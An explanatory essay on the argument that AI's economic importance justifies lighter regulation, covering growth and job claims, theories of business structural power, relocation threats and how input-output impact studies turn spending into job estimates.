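# Claims of Economic Importance and the Regulation of AI Companies

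## The argument that AI is too important to the economy to regulate

AI companies and their allies often argue that the industry supplies so much growth and so many jobs that regulating it would damage the whole economy. The venture capitalist David Sacks made a version of this argument on X on 3 May 2026, writing that "stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy". Sacks had been President Trump's top adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until March, as Bove reported in *Trump's former AI czar says the quiet part out loud* (2026). By May he sat on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to Stocktwits' *AI Spending Surge Could Add 3% To US GDP* (2026).

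Sacks made the political argument that "Polls may show that AI is not popular, but economic growth is," and said that AI had supplied 75% of GDP growth in the first quarter of 2026. GDP, or gross domestic product, is the value of all the final goods and services a country produces in a given period, and growth is the rise in that total after inflation. Earlier, while in office, Sacks had similarly warned that a reversal of AI investment would risk a recession, adding, "We can't afford to go backwards," according to Asianet Newsable. The investor Marc Andreessen reposted the May statement with the comment "Co-sign." (Andreessen, 2026).

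Growth has sped up since then. BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), the official US release, reported annual growth rates of 2.2% in the second quarter and 3.4% in the third. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, reported a revised third-quarter figure of 4.3%. People who make Sacks's argument can now cite faster growth than he could in May.

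### The steps of the argument

Hardly anyone who uses the argument writes it out in full. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The AI industry supplies much of the economy's growth and many of its jobs.
2. A given rule would reduce the industry's investment.
3. The loss would exceed the benefit of the rule.
4. The government should therefore drop the rule or weaken it.

In that sentence, Sacks describes how much of the economy now depends on AI but doesn't address what any particular law would do. Very few of the laws under discussion would stop progress in AI. Many of them are safety requirements, which are legal duties on AI developers or users meant to prevent harm, such as testing, risk assessment or incident reporting. Colorado passed an early example, SB 24-205, in 2024. According to the Common Sense Institute (2025), a free-enterprise think tank, the law would have required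 businesses that used AI in decisions about things like jobs, loans, housing or medical care to manage the risk of discrimination, assess their systems every year, tell people that AI was involved and let them appeal.

The economic argument against a law regulating AI depends on how much investment would be lost because of the law, which the industry's size alone doesn't determine. The loss could be large, but it could also be small even in an enormous industry, much as the largest employer in a town may hardly notice the price of its fire extinguishers.

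The claim that a rule will cut investment is much easier to believe for some rules than for others. A moratorium on data centres stops construction by design, and the only doubt is whether the investment is delayed or goes elsewhere. A tax discourages construction by making it more expensive. CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (2026), from a trade association for computer and communications firms, treats a proposed 25% chip tariff as a 15.6% tax on data-centre construction, and predicts that companies would relocate, cancel or delay about a fifth of what they plan to build by 2030. The size of that effect is open to dispute, but it is clear how the tariff could reduce investment.

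A duty to assess risks works less directly. It takes up staff time and exposes firms to lawsuits, and anyone predicting its economic effect has to estimate or assume how much less firms will produce as a result. The Common Sense Institute assumed that the Colorado law would raise production costs by 1% in six industries, and used an economic model to calculate a loss of roughly 40,000 jobs in 2030. It could use the model to calculate the effects of a 1% rise in costs, but not to establish whether the law would have caused that rise, which the premise about investment depends on.

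The comparison of loss with benefit gets the least attention. Tomkowitz (2026), in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, testified on a package of New York City bills for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the national business federation. That testimony did make the comparison openly, saying the bills could burden businesses "without commensurate benefits for consumers". Showing this requires an estimate of the benefits. The Common Sense Institute acknowledges that its Colorado study generally leaves out effects on consumers, so even if the figure of 40,000 jobs were exactly right, it could not show that the law did more harm than good.

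Sacks himself has also applied the argument oddly. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he told Anthropic and OpenAI they could slow down if they wished, and said that product liability should discipline AI rather than a system of government approvals. If slower AI progress is ruinous for the economy, it should be about as ruinous when the companies choose it. Sacks seems to object at least partly to who decides, which is a respectable objection but separate from the economic one.

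### Four kinds of claim

People in this debate cite figures on the size of the industry, its share of economic growth, the jobs it supports, or the cost of a proposed rule.

The Data Center Coalition's *2026 PwC Report* (2026) is a current example of a claim about size. The coalition, a trade association, hired the consultancy PwC, which estimated that US data centres contributed $927 billion to GDP in 2024, up from $768 billion in 2023. These figures measure value added, which is an industry's sales minus what it buys from other firms. Suppose a chipmaker that buys no inputs sells a $60 chip to a firm that builds it into a $100 server. Their sales total $160, but the country has produced only one $100 server. Value added is $60 for the chipmaker and $40 for the server firm. The sum of value added over all industries is GDP.

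PwC's total is a gross contribution, which counts all the activity linked to an industry. A net contribution subtracts imports or activity that would have existed anyway, and can be much smaller. The economist James Hamilton noted in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) that AI investment was making a big contribution to growth, but that much of the money went on imported goods, so the net contribution "was more modest".

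Claims about AI's share of growth tend to produce the most striking percentages. CCIA says that data-centre construction represented 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025. Sacks, in his earlier warning, credited AI-related investment with nearly half of growth in the same six months, so estimates can differ widely even among people on the same side of the argument. A large share of growth is also a much smaller share of GDP. Growth in the first quarter of 2026 was 2%, so three quarters of it comes to about 1.5% of GDP. Asianet Newsable's account of Sacks's warning mistakenly says that AI investment made up nearly half of GDP.

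These percentages don't show what would have happened without the industry, the project or the rule. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, complains that commentators subtract data-centre construction from growth and treat the remainder as the economy without AI, as if the builders and the capital would otherwise sit idle. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, thinks that AI is already drawing resources away from other investment, pointing out that businesses in parts of the country cannot find construction workers and that construction other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025. West (2026) made a similar point about capital in testimony to a Senate committee, and expected manufacturers to feel the effect acutely. The AI boom may still add to growth, but the loss from a smaller boom would be less than the subtraction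 suggests, and the GDP tables don't show how much less.

Job claims have the same structure. The Data Center Coalition's figure is 5.5 million jobs in 2024, with about one million in the industry itself and the rest elsewhere in the economy. A counterfactual for jobs is hard to find, but researchers can sometimes approximate one. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* uses data on about 1,500 data centres and on 52 projects that companies announced and then cancelled. The cancelled projects give some idea of how a county fares when a planned data centre isn't built.

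Of the four, only the cost of a proposed rule bears directly on whether to pass it. Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, extended the Common Sense Institute's Colorado study to the whole country and warned of up to 713,000 lost jobs and $53.7 billion in lost GDP by 2030. They write that the institute "projects" the 1%, although the institute assumed it, and they call it a fall in productivity, although the institute modelled a rise in costs. They also cite a loss of $7 billion in "economic output" for Colorado. Output is close to total sales, so it double-counts the goods and services that businesses buy from each other to make their own products. The institute's own figure for lost GDP, which excludes this double counting, is a little over $4 billion.

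CCIA equates $90 billion a year with roughly 0.29% of GDP, which would make the Chamber's $53.7 billion about 0.17%. That is a lot of money, and 713,000 people out of work would be a serious harm, but it is nowhere near halting the economy. The estimate also comes from an opponent of the rule. Other opponents estimate much larger losses. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, estimates that strict AI rules would eliminate $38 billion in economic activity and about 54,000 jobs every year in Florida alone.

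These claims come from several kinds of sources, which sometimes repeat one another. A business federation turned a think tank's estimate for one state into a national estimate that it addressed to Congress. Sacks drew on a report by the bank Morgan Stanley to forecast how much AI spending would add to growth, and Andreessen repeated the forecast. Officials also make the argument. President Trump warned leaders at an Asia-Pacific summit in November against rules that would "stifle" the industry, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). Companies are divided. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes technology executives asking for rules that Trump and Congress showed little urgency to write.

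### Why a regulator should care about the cost

Economic cost can be a good reason to oppose a rule even when the numbers offered are weak. Rules cost money, and usually not only for the firms they bind. The White House's *Promoting Prosperity through Regulatory Reform* (2026) makes the usual case that compliance diverts money from investment and innovation, and that complicated rules protect established firms from newcomers who cannot afford to follow them. The concern about newcomers doesn't depend on the size of the industry, and Sacks raised it again on 30 November 2026 when he opposed a proposal to apply safety rules to AI models above 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of computing. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that leading models use about a hundred times as much, so the rules would also cover smaller developers,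 who have less money to absorb the expense.

Prescriptive rules may also prevent useful technology from being built, which the Cato Institute (2025), a libertarian think tank, calls the opportunity cost of regulation. Such losses are easy to overlook because nobody complains about the absence of a tool they have never seen. *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy* (Brown, 2026) reports that the head of Providence, a large nonprofit health system, told a Federal Reserve conference in November that AI transcription saves some physicians two to four hours of paperwork a day. A rule that kept such tools out of hospitals for a year would be a loss to doctors and patients, whatever its effect on GDP.

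Gains of that sort are a separate source of growth from the construction boom. Spending on a data centre counts towards GDP during construction, even if the building later proves useless. Productivity, meaning how much an economy produces from the same labour and capital, raises living standards for longer but arrives late, because businesses first have to adopt the technology, as the White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains. Andreessen, who now co-leads a Federal Reserve task force on jobs and productivity, told the same conference that the gains may disappoint because regulation and other barriers hold back change in health care, education and housing. If he is right, some of the rules that most limit AI's economic benefits apply to its customers, and relaxing safety requirements on its developers would do little about them.

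The harms that AI regulation is meant to prevent also have economic costs. Fox Business' *AI could unleash 'single greatest productivity revolution' if Washington avoids overreach* covers a report by the advocacy group Unleash Prosperity, which warns against premature regulation. The article also reports critics' warnings about cyberattacks, job losses, disinformation and misuse. A cyberattack that shuts a hospital reduces economic output, as compliance costs do. A regulator who wants growth therefore has reason to count the losses a rule would prevent as well as the cost of the rule.

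### Whether a claim is true and whether it moves officials

A claim's accuracy and its influence need separate evidence, because people can believe false claims and ignore true ones. Yglesias, for example, thinks it is a mistake to subtract data centres from economic growth, but suspects that this argument led the Trump administration to present itself as the industry's greatest friend.

Colorado shows how hard it can be to tell whether an economic estimate influenced a decision. In May 2025 the state's attorney general asked legislators to delay SB 24-205 by a year, partly to avoid putting Colorado "at a competitive disadvantage in an emerging field" (Weiser, *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, 2025). The Common Sense Institute published its job estimates three months later, so his request evidently did not depend on them. In May 2026, weeks before the law was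 due to take effect, the state replaced it with a lighter one that concentrates on disclosure (Arnold & Porter, *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough*, 2026). Because the original law never took effect, the forecast cannot be checked against what happened. The Colorado Sun's *Colorado's AI-regulation missteps offer lessons for state and federal lawmakers* (2026), an opinion piece that the state chamber of commerce posted in June, still cites a projected loss of $5.5 billion and 30,000 jobs from another scenario in the same study.

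Officials sometimes openly give an economic reason for rejecting regulation. Governor Janet Mills of Maine vetoed a statewide moratorium on new data centres in 2026 because it would have stopped the $550 million conversion of a closed mill, Fortune (2026) reported. She was weighing one known project in one town, which is much firmer evidence than a national total. She also signed a separate law that denied data centres state tax incentives. In New York, the trade association NetChoice opposed a moratorium bill by arguing, in *New York's Data Center Moratorium Would Shut Out the Communities*, that a typical large data centre would bring $750 million in initial investment and 300 permanent jobs. New York still became the first state to impose a statewide moratorium, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026), which also cites polls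 in which 70% of Americans oppose AI data centres in their communities.

An industry may influence officials without claiming to be economically important, because a governor can see a closed mill and a president can read the growth figures without a trade association's help. Theories of business power start from this possibility.

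## Why governments defer to firms whose investment they need

Political scientists say a firm has structural power when a government needs its investment and jobs, even if the firm never lobbies. Instrumental power comes from deliberate political action such as lobbying, donations and hiring former officials. It usually leaves traces, because somebody attends a meeting or writes a cheque. Structural power is harder to trace, because a governor who quietly drops an idea for fear of losing a data centre leaves almost no evidence.

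Some writers on AI use the term more broadly. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, follows the scholar Susan Strange in defining structural power as the capacity to shape the frameworks within which others operate, for instance by controlling cloud platforms or supply chains. In this sense, a chip designer may have a lot of power over a country where it has never built anything. The argument about growth and jobs depends on the narrower meaning.

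### From investment to votes

The political scientist Charles Lindblom gave the best-known account in *Politics and Markets* (1977) and returned to it in "The Market as Prison" (1982), which Ferguson and Rogers reprint in *The Political Economy*. In his account, market societies leave private firms to organise most work and to decide what to build, where and when. A government can't order a company to expand the way it can order a civil servant to do a job, so it has to make expansion worthwhile for the company.

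Firms invest when they expect a profit, so a measure that lowers expected profits tends to lower investment. Lower investment means fewer jobs and smaller incomes. Voters hold the government responsible, and officials lose office while the executives who cut the investment keep their jobs. Officials who foresee this avoid the measure or compensate firms for it, for example with a tax benefit.

When businesses respond to regulation by investing less, Lindblom calls it an "automatic punishing recoil". This can happen without a conspiracy, because a manager who shelves an expansion when new regulations are coming is only being careful with the company's money. In Lindblom's own town, a chemical plant gave off fumes that smelled bad and irritated people's eyes. The town and state governments were reluctant to stop the fumes because they feared the plant would move to another state, a fear they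 could have had even if the owners never threatened to leave.

Other groups can withhold effort too, but Lindblom thinks they rarely harm the public as much as businesses do. When professors grumble, hardly anyone is worse off. Railway workers can paralyse traffic, but only occasionally, because they have to organise to do it. A business slowdown raises unemployment and can happen without any organising.

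Lindblom also admits that business people often exaggerate. When the carmaker Chrysler sought government help, it blamed environmental regulations for its financial troubles, a claim he thought almost certainly wrong. He adds that firms often predict dire consequences from rules they know they can accept. An official who hears such a prediction has to work out whether it is exaggerated.

*The Ruling Class Does Not Rule*, which the sociologist Fred Block published in 1977 and Jacobin later reprinted, presents a Marxist version of the argument. Block wanted to explain why governments tend to serve the interests of capitalists, even though capitalists don't run them and have no common plan. He argued that officials of any ideology need a reasonable level of economic activity, because tax revenue and borrowing depend on it and because public support falls when unemployment rises. In his view,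 this gives investors a veto over policy, which they exercise just by investing less. He thought lobbying and donations strengthened this influence but were not necessary for it.

In Block's account, investment depends on business confidence, the sum of firms' judgements about things like stability, taxes and government interference. He considers it a crude measure because investors look at how politics will affect their own profits, so their confidence can fall in response to a reform that would help business in the long run. If he is right, a drop in AI investment after a new safety law would be a real loss, but it wouldn't show that the law was bad for the economy. The law might also prevent an accident that would drive away many of the industry's customers.

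### Lobbying with an economic argument

Hacker and Pierson (2002), in *Business Power and Social Policy*, describe structural power as a signal. Officials can infer from the prospect of lost investment that a policy may be costly, but not what to do instead. Hacker and Pierson expect structural power to matter most in keeping proposals off the agenda, and instrumental power to matter more in settling the details of a bill. For example, a legislature might give up the idea of licensing AI developers because it fears that they will leave, which would be an effect of structural power. Company lobbyists might then use instrumental power to get a milder bill to define "developer" narrowly.

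An economic impact study, which estimates the jobs, income or GDP linked to an industry, involves both kinds of power. Commissioning a study and taking it to legislators is deliberate political action, but the study persuades them by describing how much they stand to lose if the investment goes away. *Structural Power and the Politics of Bank Capital Regulation in the UK* (Bell and Hindmoor, 2017) argues that the two kinds of power often work together, and *Structural power in comparative political economy* (Fairfield, 2015) recommends assessing them together for that reason.

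A large publicity campaign about jobs is hard to interpret, because it might add to power the industry already has or make up for a lack of it. Hacker and Pierson expect firms to rely more on lobbying where structural power fails. In a comparison of national bank rescues, Woll (2016) found that finance had the most structural power when banks took no collective action and left governments to stabilise the economy.

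Votes on bills can also mislead. Suppose a legislature chooses between two weak disclosure bills and passes the one AI companies like less. The companies lose the vote, but they may have won earlier, when nobody proposed mandatory testing. Hacker and Pierson also warn that firms may publicly support a measure because it is the best they can hope to get. The technology executives who have asked for AI regulation may sincerely want it, or they may expect some regulation anyway and prefer to help write it.

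Legislators sometimes abandon bills because they are badly drafted, because something more urgent comes up, or because few people wanted them, so a dropped proposal is not always a victory for business. Researchers who want to measure structural power have to look for a pattern across many decisions, including how agencies write and enforce rules.

### Why business often loses

Earlier scholars struggled to reconcile governments' heavy dependence on investors with how often business loses, according to *Structural power and political science in the post-crisis era* (Culpepper 2015). *Are We All Amazon Primed?* (Culpepper and Thelen 2020) recounts that the political scientist David Vogel had already pointed in 1987 to the lack of evidence that business gets its way always and everywhere. This is a good objection to the view that structural power is constant. Most later writers have replied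 that this power varies, and have tried to work out when it is strong.

Vogel argued in *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989) that the influence of business depends partly on the state of the economy, rising when people worry about growth and falling when they take prosperity for granted. Block seems to say the opposite, because he thinks the investors' veto fails in deep depressions, as well as in major wars and post-war reconstruction. But both could be right. In an ordinary slump, officials still hope that private firms will revive the economy and don't want to discourage them, whereas in a depression investment has already collapsed and firms have little left to withdraw.

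Swank (1992), in *Politics and the Structural Dependence of the State in Democratic Capitalist Nations*, tested the idea on 16 affluent democracies from 1965 to 1984. Governments tended to cut corporate taxes when business investment was low, and the cuts were larger during economic crises, which fits Vogel's view. But the effect was relatively small, so most of the variation in corporate taxes must have other causes.

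If Vogel is right, the fast growth of late 2026 should make AI easier to regulate, because voters have less reason to worry about the economy. Sacks avoids that conclusion by crediting AI with the growth, which would make the growth another reason to leave the industry alone.

A more technical objection is that taking money from investors need not reduce investment. Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988) reached this conclusion using a formal model in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*. With the right taxes and transfers, almost any division of consumption between workers and owners is compatible with continued private investment. But they also found that a policy that would not reduce investment once in force can still reduce it while firms are waiting for the policy to take effect.

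A tax can raise money without making an investment less attractive. Suppose a firm can invest $100 today and receive $110 in a year, a return of 10%. The government then introduces a 40% tax that lets firms deduct investment in full when they make it. The deduction saves the firm $40, so the project costs it only $60. The firm pays $44 in tax on the $110 and keeps $66, which is still a return of 10%.

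Now suppose the tax starts next year. A firm that invests today gets no deduction. It pays the full $100 and still keeps only $66, so it would do better to wait.

The model is about taxes and doesn't directly cover AI safety requirements. But if firms react to both in a similar way, a long wait before a requirement takes effect could do more damage than the requirement itself. Businesses in Colorado had about two years to prepare for an AI law that never took effect, and the public got no protection from it.

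Public attention also affects how much governments defer to firms. Culpepper's 2011 work on "quiet politics" stressed how much business gains from knowing more than legislators and journalists do. This advantage should be greatest on issues to which voters pay little attention. Bell and Hindmoor write that bank regulation was one such issue until the 2008 crisis. In AI policy, data centres attract a lot of public attention, and large majorities in some polls oppose them locally. The exact wording of a testing requirement attracts much less, and officials are more likely to hear about it only from the companies it would cover.

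### When officials stop believing the forecast

Structural power restrains officials through their own predictions of what firms will do, and those predictions may be wrong. Bell and Hindmoor therefore argue that this power depends partly on whether officials believe that an industry's investment is essential and that a given rule would reduce it. They reject Lindblom's view that structural power is automatic.

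The evidence comes from British bank regulation. A bank's capital is its shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. The capital of British banks had fallen to 2.5% of their assets before the 2008 crisis, and regulators wanted them to hold more. The Institute of International Finance, a bank lobby group, forecast in 2010 that a 2% increase in capital levels would destroy nine million jobs across the eurozone, the United States and Japan. The British Bankers' Association commissioned PwC, the consultancy that the Data Center Coalition later hired, to write a report on the supply of credit. For a while the argument worked, and senior politicians in both main British parties warned that stricter requirements could hold back the recovery.

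From about 2011, officials at the Bank of England disputed the reasoning behind these forecasts. The banks had described capital as money set aside, which they could not lend. The officials replied that capital is a source of funds, like deposits or borrowing, so a bank that raises more of it can lend more. The banks then pointed out that raising money from shareholders costs more than borrowing it. The officials answered that borrowing was cheap partly because lenders expected the government to rescue a failing bank. They added that shareholders demanded high returns partly because banks held so little capital that small losses could wipe it out.

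By about 2012 the banks had stopped arguing that higher capital requirements would reduce lending. They had to increase their main type of capital from 7% of risk-weighted assets at the end of 2011 to over 11%. Finance remained important to the economy in 2015, when it and related professional services employed 7% of British workers and produced 12% of output.

Institutions and public opinion had changed as well as beliefs. The government had given the Bank of England new committees with the authority to set capital rules and the staff to analyse them. The public was angry with the banks after a series of scandals, especially the discovery in 2012 that some had rigged LIBOR, an important interest rate. Bell and Hindmoor acknowledge that these influences are difficult to separate. The officials might have lost the same argument at a time when the public was less angry.

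The banks also kept some of their influence. HSBC and Standard Chartered again threatened to move abroad, and in 2015 the government cut a levy on banks, although it added a tax on their profits. The Bank of England had shown that banks could hold more capital without lending less, but that finding did not address whether they would stay in London.

### A simple decision rule

An illustrative decision rule shows how a belief can change a decision. Suppose that an official adopts a safety requirement only if

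B > C + pL

where B is the benefit of the requirement, C is the cost of complying with it, p is the chance that it will drive investment away, and L is the loss if that happens. The official has to estimate p and L, so the decision depends on what he or she believes about them. Let B be 10 and C be 2, in whatever units the official likes. These invented numbers give four cases:

| Believed chance (p) | Believed loss (L) | C + pL | Decision |
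|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 60 | 5 | Adopt |
| 0.05 | 100 | 7 | Adopt |
| 0.10 | 60 | 8 | Adopt |
| 0.10 | 100 | 12 | Reject |

The requirement's benefit and compliance cost are the same in every row. An official in the top row adopts the requirement, and raising either p or L alone doesn't change that decision. Raising both does, because the expected loss is their product, pL, which rises from 3 to 10. A study of an industry's size can raise L and a threat to leave can raise p, so the two are more persuasive together than either is alone.

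If the true values are p = 0.05 and L = 60, a company that persuades the official they are 0.1 and 100 gains power it would not have if the official knew the true values. The company can do this without saying anything false. L should be a net loss, but an official may take it from a gross total, such as PwC's figure for data centres. And p should include only the risk that the requirement adds, since companies cancel projects for many other reasons.

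Persuasion can also make officials more accurate. If the true values are 0.1 and 100 but the official believes they are 0.05 and 60, a company that explains its plans honestly may prevent a serious mistake.

Officials are more likely to discover that they have underestimated the risk of a company leaving than that they have overestimated it, because they see how the company responds only if they adopt the requirement. If they reject it out of an exaggerated fear, they never learn that the company would have stayed, so the fear can last a long time. The Bank of England's officials avoided this problem by questioning the reasoning behind the forecast, without waiting for an experiment.

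The rule is much simpler than real politics. It treats investment as either staying or leaving, when a company is more likely to delay or shrink a project. It also counts all gains and losses equally, but in Lindblom's account officials fear for their own careers, so they may give more weight to a visible factory closure than to a prevented accident.

### Could AI companies leave?

Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, suggest that AI companies could deter strict oversight by threatening to relocate. They give the example of Singapore, where the technology industry contributed 17.7% of GDP in 2024. They also list ways for governments to push back, such as restricting access to electricity grids or chips. These possibilities are plausible, but Singh and Reuel don't measure how often relocation threats change a decision. A threat's credibility depends on what the company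 would have to move or give up.

Data centres are hard to move once built. Hacker and Pierson expect firms with immobile assets to have less structural power, because officials know they can't easily leave. Before construction starts, though, a developer may have many possible sites, so it can credibly threaten to choose another. A company's bargaining position is therefore strongest at this stage. It keeps some influence afterwards because it may want to expand, and it will eventually have to replace the computers and could put the new ones elsewhere.

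Moving a data centre would often not free a company from a safety requirement. If New York regulates the AI models that companies offer to New Yorkers, the law applies whether the models run in New York or Texas. A company could refuse to build in New York as a protest, but it would give up a site it wanted and still have to obey the law. That might make sense if the company hoped to discourage other states from passing similar laws, but otherwise the threat is not very convincing.

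Researchers and executives can move more easily than buildings. But they have families and colleagues, so a company that moved its headquarters to avoid a law might lose some of the people it most needs. A small start-up could probably move more easily than a large developer.

A firm can be sure of escaping a rule on its sales in a market only if it stops selling there. Culpepper and Reinke's 2014 research on bank rescues shows why some firms can do this and others can't. During the 2008 crisis, HSBC was in a strong position with the British government because Britain was a relatively small part of its business. The healthy American banks depended on the American market for their future, so they could not credibly defy their regulators. Partly as a result, American taxpayers received some of the gains from the rescue.

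AI companies and the places where they operate depend on each other, but the industry's figures for jobs and GDP measure only how much the economy needs the companies. An official judging whether a company will leave also has to consider how much it needs the customers, electricity and staff it would leave behind. A developer might well withdraw a product from a small state, but leaving the whole American market would cost it far more.

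Withdrawing a product might also pressure officials in a different way. Culpepper and Thelen argue that large technology platforms get much of their influence from users, who rely on the platforms every day and resent any law that makes them less convenient to use. They call this platform power and distinguish it from structural power because officials fear angry users more than lost investment. They note that Google and Facebook employ relatively few people, and that nobody expects them to stop investing in their platforms because of regulation. The data-centre boom has since given officials more investment to worry about, so companies that run both popular chatbots and large construction programmes may now have both kinds of power.

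Platform power is weaker when people think as citizens rather than consumers, for instance when they worry about privacy or the fairness of elections. Someone may enjoy using a chatbot and still want the government to regulate the company that makes it.

Governments can also change how easy it is for companies to leave. *Structuring Power* (Farrell and Newman, 2015) identifies two ways: extending the reach of a government's own rules, and reshaping the rules of other jurisdictions. A state extends its reach when it regulates every AI model offered to its residents. If it also persuades its neighbours to pass the same law, companies have fewer places to go. According to *The American Political Economy* (Hacker, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues), such coordination is difficult in the United States, where companies often succeed in evading rules or leaving.

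Competition between countries makes officials cautious for another reason. An American AI developer is unlikely to move to China, but an official may fear that even a short delay would let Chinese companies get ahead, and may put a very high value on L for reasons of national security. Figures on jobs and GDP provide little evidence about whether that fear is justified.

Hacker and Pierson found that before the Great Depression, American state leaders avoided many social reforms because they feared that businesses would move to other states. The Depression shifted policymaking to the federal government, so businesses could no longer escape a reform by moving to another state. Employers had to rely more on lobbying, in a hostile political climate, and Congress passed the Social Security Act in 1935.

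A company's threat to invest in another state can matter a great deal to a governor but very little to Congress. If a company moves a planned data centre from Ohio to Indiana, Ohio loses the whole project, while the country may lose almost nothing.

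## How an impact study turns spending into jobs

Officials who fear losing a project often use an economic impact study to judge how much their region would lose. The company can say how many people it plans to employ, but nobody can count the accountants, electricians and cooks elsewhere whose jobs would depend on the project, so analysts estimate the number. Most use input-output analysis, which traces purchases from one industry to the next.

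*Economic and Fiscal Impact Analyses*, a 2009 guide by Chervin and Kyle for local governments in Tennessee, gives the example of a new plant that makes 25,000 cars a year. The jobs at the plant are the direct effect. The plant needs up to 125,000 tyres a year, so tyre makers hire people and order more rubber, and these jobs among suppliers are the indirect effect. Workers at the plant and its suppliers spend their wages in shops and restaurants, which hire more staff, and these jobs are the induced effect. If the plant employs 100 people and the jobs multiplier is 1.8, the total is 180 jobs.

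### From a table of purchases to a multiplier

The calculation starts with a table of what industries buy from each other. An imaginary region with two industries might have this one, in millions of dollars:

| Seller | Sales to services firms | Sales to manufacturers | Sales to final buyers | Total sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Services | 10 | 20 | 70 | 100 |
| Manufacturing | 30 | 10 | 60 | 100 |

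Final buyers are households, governments, firms making investments, and customers outside the region. The first column of sales shows that services firms buy $10 million of services and $30 million of manufactured goods to sell $100 million of services. Each dollar of services therefore takes 10 cents of services and 30 cents of manufactured goods. These proportions are the industry's recipe, and the recipes of all the industries form a matrix, A.

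Let x be the total output of each industry and f the final demand for its products. Output has to cover what the industries buy from each other, which is Ax, as well as what final buyers want:

x = Ax + f

Solving for x gives

x = (I − A)⁻¹f

where I is the identity matrix, the matrix version of the number 1. For the imaginary region, the two matrices are:

| | A: services | A: manufacturing | (I − A)⁻¹: services | (I − A)⁻¹: manufacturing |
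|---|---|---|---|---|
| Services | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.20 | 0.27 |
| Manufacturing | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| Column total | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.60 | 1.47 |

An extra dollar of final demand for services requires $1.20 of services and $0.40 of manufactured goods, so the output multiplier for services is 1.60. Adding up the inputs round by round gives the same answer. Producing a dollar of services takes 40 cents of inputs, producing those inputs takes another 13 cents, and the next round takes about 5. The rounds keep shrinking and add up to 60 cents, which brings total output to $1.60.

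Sales in the region have risen by $1.60, but its GDP has risen by only $1. After paying for inputs, services firms add 60 cents of value per dollar of sales and manufacturers add 70 cents, so the total value added is $1.20 × 0.60 + $0.40 × 0.70 = $1. The other 60 cents of sales is double counting. In a real region, GDP would usually rise by less than $1 at this stage, because some of the inputs would come from elsewhere.

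### Adding household spending

The figure of 1.60 is a Type I multiplier, which covers direct and indirect effects. A Type II multiplier also covers induced effects. Analysts calculate it by adding households to the matrix as if they were a third industry, which sells labour and buys goods and services.

Suppose workers in both industries earn 25 cents for every dollar of sales and spend half their earnings on local services. The rest goes to taxes, savings and products from outside the region. Workers earn 40 cents from the $1.60 of output and spend 20 cents of it on local services. That spending leads to another 32 cents of output, from which workers earn 8 cents, and so on. Together these rounds add 40 cents of output, which raises the multiplier from 1.60 to 2.00.

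To turn output into jobs, the analyst multiplies each industry's output by the number of people it employs per dollar of sales. If both industries employ five people per million dollars of sales, an extra $1 million of demand for services supports five jobs directly, eight counting suppliers, and ten also counting household spending.

In the United States, many analysts take their multipliers from RIMS II, a model that the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) maintains. Two of its economists, Bess and Ambargis (2011), in *Input-Output Models for Impact Analysis*, work through the case of a university in Austin, Texas, that attracts new students from outside the area, who pay $10 million in tuition. Their multipliers imply the following numbers of jobs, depending on the region and the type of multiplier:

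| Region | Type I | Type II |
|---|---|---|
| Travis County | 148 | 185 |
| Austin metropolitan area | 180 | 240 |
| Texas | 188 | 264 |

The highest figure is 78% above the lowest, although the students and their tuition are the same. A larger region has a larger multiplier because it contains more of the suppliers and more of the workers' homes. The state figure might suit a state legislator, but a county official who quoted it would be claiming 79 jobs that the same model places outside the county.

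When a company threatens to leave, Type II multipliers can also overstate the economic loss its departure would cause. They assume that laid-off workers would cut all the spending their lost wages paid for. Bess and Ambargis point out that workers who receive unemployment benefits cut their spending by less, and they recommend Type I multipliers for such cases.

### What the model takes for granted

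The Bureau of Economic Analysis (2025) describes RIMS II results as approximate and best suited to small or medium changes in a regional economy. Bess and Ambargis, giving their own views and not the agency's, add that many people treat the results as upper bounds because several assumptions tend to overstate a project's effects.

One assumption is that an industry needs the same inputs for each unit of output, so if its output doubles, the model doubles all its inputs, including workers. But an amusement park that opens a new rollercoaster can sell more tickets without hiring many more people. When the Adelaide Grand Prix brought extra business to local transport firms, they mostly gave their existing staff longer hours, and researchers found almost no new permanent jobs at those firms.

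The model also assumes that every firm in an industry buys inputs in the same proportions, which is wrong for a winery that generates its own electricity. The data behind those proportions can be outdated. Current RIMS II multipliers combine regional data for 2024 with national input-output data for 2017, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis, so a study of an AI data centre that opens in 2026 would use its industry's purchasing patterns from nine years earlier. Spending patterns change over time. The Bureau's *Benchmark Update of the Regional Input-Output Modeling System* (2019) reported that household spending rates had fallen in every state and that imports had risen, both of which lowered multipliers.

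The model also assumes that prices stay constant and that workers and equipment are idle, so firms can hire as many people as they need at the going wage. This is fairly realistic in a slump. When workers are scarce, firms on a new project have to outbid other employers for them. The economist David Hughes warned in Choices (2003), a magazine on farm and resource issues, that rising wages could force other businesses to cut jobs. The shortages of construction workers that Baker described suggest that the assumption fails for some AI projects. More complex models allow prices to change, but they usually contain less detail about individual industries.

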